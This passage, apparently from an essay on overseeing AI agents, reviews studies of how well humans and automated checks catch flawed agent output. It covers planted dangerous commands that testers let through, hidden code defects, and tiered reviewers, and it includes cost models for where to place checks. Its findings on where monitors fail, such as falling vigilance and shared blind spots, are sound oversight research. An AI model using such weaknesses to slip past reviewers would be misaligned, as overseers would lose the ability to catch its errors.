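| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code with a hidden defect | 39% | not reported | 10.8 minutes if caught, 5.8 if missed |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Answers from an agent that browses the web | 54% | 8% | 3.9 minutes |

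These rates would raise the 50-step agent's success from 61% to between 65% and 79%, instead of to 90%. This is only an illustration, because two of the studies tested finished outputs.

In the Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent without knowing which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands.

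The testers worked in a test environment and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. The comparison also leaves out false alarms.

The counts also suggest that a person would add little to the automated check. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers blocked only 6 of them. If the testers' misses had been independent of the check's, they would have blocked about 16. In THERP's terms, the degree of dependence was about 62%, which is above the "high" level. Both probably missed some of the same commands because those commands looked harmless.

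Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete short programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the provided tests didn't reveal. Participants were told that the tests covered only basic functionality, but they still handed in 43 of 71 defective programs without repairing them. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found a similar habit among professional developers, who used passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct.

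Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect. In 79% of the missed cases, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they resolved the defect, but some of that time must have gone into repairing it. Catch rates ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a single miss rate for a reviewer would be far off for some tasks.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task immediately before had failing tests, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

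Better displays have had mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge whether an agent's answers were right, using either a plain log of its actions or a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. With the new one, they found errors about 40 seconds faster, but their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Some participants justified a wrong judgement by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Their judgement depended on the agent, because they had believed its own account of its work.

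### Automated reviewers in tiers

Letting other models review first can also save human attention. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) arranged medical AI agents in three tiers, modelled on how nurses, physicians and specialists pass cases upwards. Each agent gives a risk level, its confidence, its reasoning and a recommendation on whether to escalate the case. One recommendation to escalate can send the case up, although the next tier may return it with feedback. A final agent combines all the opinions.

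With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system scored 62.0% on a medical triage benchmark, compared with 57.1% for the best alternatives. On a separate safety test, removing the lowest tier reduced performance the most. Putting the strongest models in that tier worked almost as well as using them everywhere, which suggests using the better reviewer for early checks. The system also referred some cases to humans when its agents were more than 90% confident, mostly because they rated the risk high or critical. In a separate study, triage accuracy rose from 40% to 60% when clinicians gave feedback.

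The lower tiers absorbed up to 24% of individual agents' errors before they could compound, while the system overruled correct agents less than 8.4% of the time. As with a model that revises its own answers, review helps only if it fixes more answers than it breaks. If the rates were exactly 24% and 8.4%, and every overruled correct answer became wrong, the reviews would help only when agents err in more than 26% of cases, which is realistic for difficult triage decisions.

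### The cost of a finished task

A success rate doesn't show whether a reviewer is worth paying for. Let a be the cost of the agent's work in one attempt, and k now the cost of the checks. Let s be the probability that the attempt ends in a correct result that the reviewer accepts, and u the probability that it ends in a wrong result that the reviewer accepts. If each undetected failure causes a loss L, the expected cost per finished task is

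(a + k)/s + L × u/s

The first term is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. It resembles the inverse of the utility measure for spellers, with cost per correct result instead of correct results per unit of time. The second term is the expected loss from undetected failures.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies the first term to *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark that compares the quality, speed and cost of professional work by experts and AI models. On average, an expert takes 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's draft. Even if the model worked instantly, the expert could finish at most 3.7 times as many tasks. The speedup of about 100 times in OpenAI's announcement counts only the model's time.

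The actual gain depends on what happens to bad drafts. If the expert reviews one draft and, when it isn't acceptable, does the task from scratch, the speedup with GPT-5 is only 1.12 times. That figure implies that about 39% of drafts were acceptable and that generating one took four or five minutes. If the expert instead keeps asking for drafts until one is acceptable, at 114 minutes per draft, each finished task takes about 114/0.39, or roughly 290, minutes, and the speedup is 1.39 times. This assumes that a new draft is as likely to succeed as the first.

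Under the single-draft rule, if less than 28% of an agent's drafts are acceptable, using it would take more of the expert's time than it saves. These estimates could be too pessimistic, since many bad drafts need only a small repair. But they assume that the expert never accepts a bad draft, so they leave out the second term of the formula.

### Where to place the checks

The best place for a check depends on the cost of repeating work and the loss from an undetected failure. Suppose the 50-step agent from the earlier example has a reviewer whose time costs $1 a minute. Checking one step takes half a minute, a block of ten steps two minutes, and the finished result five minutes. In each case, the reviewer catches 80% of flawed work and wrongly stops 5% of good work. Each stop takes three more minutes, after which the agent repeats the step, block or whole task and the reviewer checks it again.

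The table gives the expected cost per finished task for different costs per agent step and losses per undetected failure:

| When the reviewer checks | Accepted results that are wrong | $0.10 per step, $10 loss | $0.10 per step, $1,000 loss | $10 per step, $10 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 10.1% | $47 | $158 | **$631** |
| After every ten steps | 10.4% | $23 | **$138** | $652 |
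| At the end | 12.1% | **$21** | $157 | $882 |

Checking only the result is cheapest when the agent's work costs little and a missed failure does little harm. Checking at milestones becomes cheaper once an undetected failure costs more than about $100. Checking every step is worthwhile when steps are expensive to repeat, as laboratory measurements might be.

Frequent checks barely reduce the share of accepted results that are wrong, because the reviewer catches 80% of errors however much work each check covers. Their main benefit is that the agent has less work to repeat. A reviewer may catch more errors by looking at single steps, for example if the final result hides a bad action.

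But the results with planted commands suggest that reviewers pay less attention as prompts accumulate. If the catch rate for single steps dropped from 80% to 30%, checking every step would cost $507 in the middle cost column and $819 in the last, and it would no longer be the cheapest choice in any column. Users' willingness to reject plans is another reason to prefer a few substantial checks, although a high rejection rate doesn't show that they reject the right plans.

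The table also assumes that the agent can redo any flawed work. It can't take back a payment, so an action like that has to be checked beforehand. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of its business customers' tool calls are irreversible. If a harness could recognise these actions reliably, it would interrupt a person about once every 125 steps, and an agent could combine these approvals with checks at milestones. However, the estimate comes from a model's classification of single calls, and the share could be much higher for an agent that handles payments.

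### Ranking agents by the review they need

If an agent's confidence distinguishes its good results from its bad ones, a reviewer can check only the doubtful cases. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measure how much review an agent needs to reach a required level of reliability. They search for the policy that reaches the target with the least review on one set of cases, then test it on held-out cases.

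The method was applied to 16 agent systems and 750 audits of patient records. One audit checks whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gives a verdict and a confidence score, and the policy determines whether a clinician must review the case.

| System | Accuracy without review | Cases that need review for 76% reliability |
|---|---|---|
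| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |

GPT-5.4 is slightly more accurate than Sonnet 5, but it needs about a third more human review. At ten minutes per review, 1,000 audits would take 65 hours of clinicians' time with GPT-5.4 and 49 hours with Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 probably needs less review because its confidence scores were better at identifying its wrong verdicts.

The systems are practically tied on accuracy, since a gap of 0.3 percentage points is about two of the 750 cases. But the difference in review time is large enough to matter to a hospital. If a clinician's time costs $1 a minute, Sonnet 5 would be cheaper overall unless running it cost at least 96 cents more per audit.
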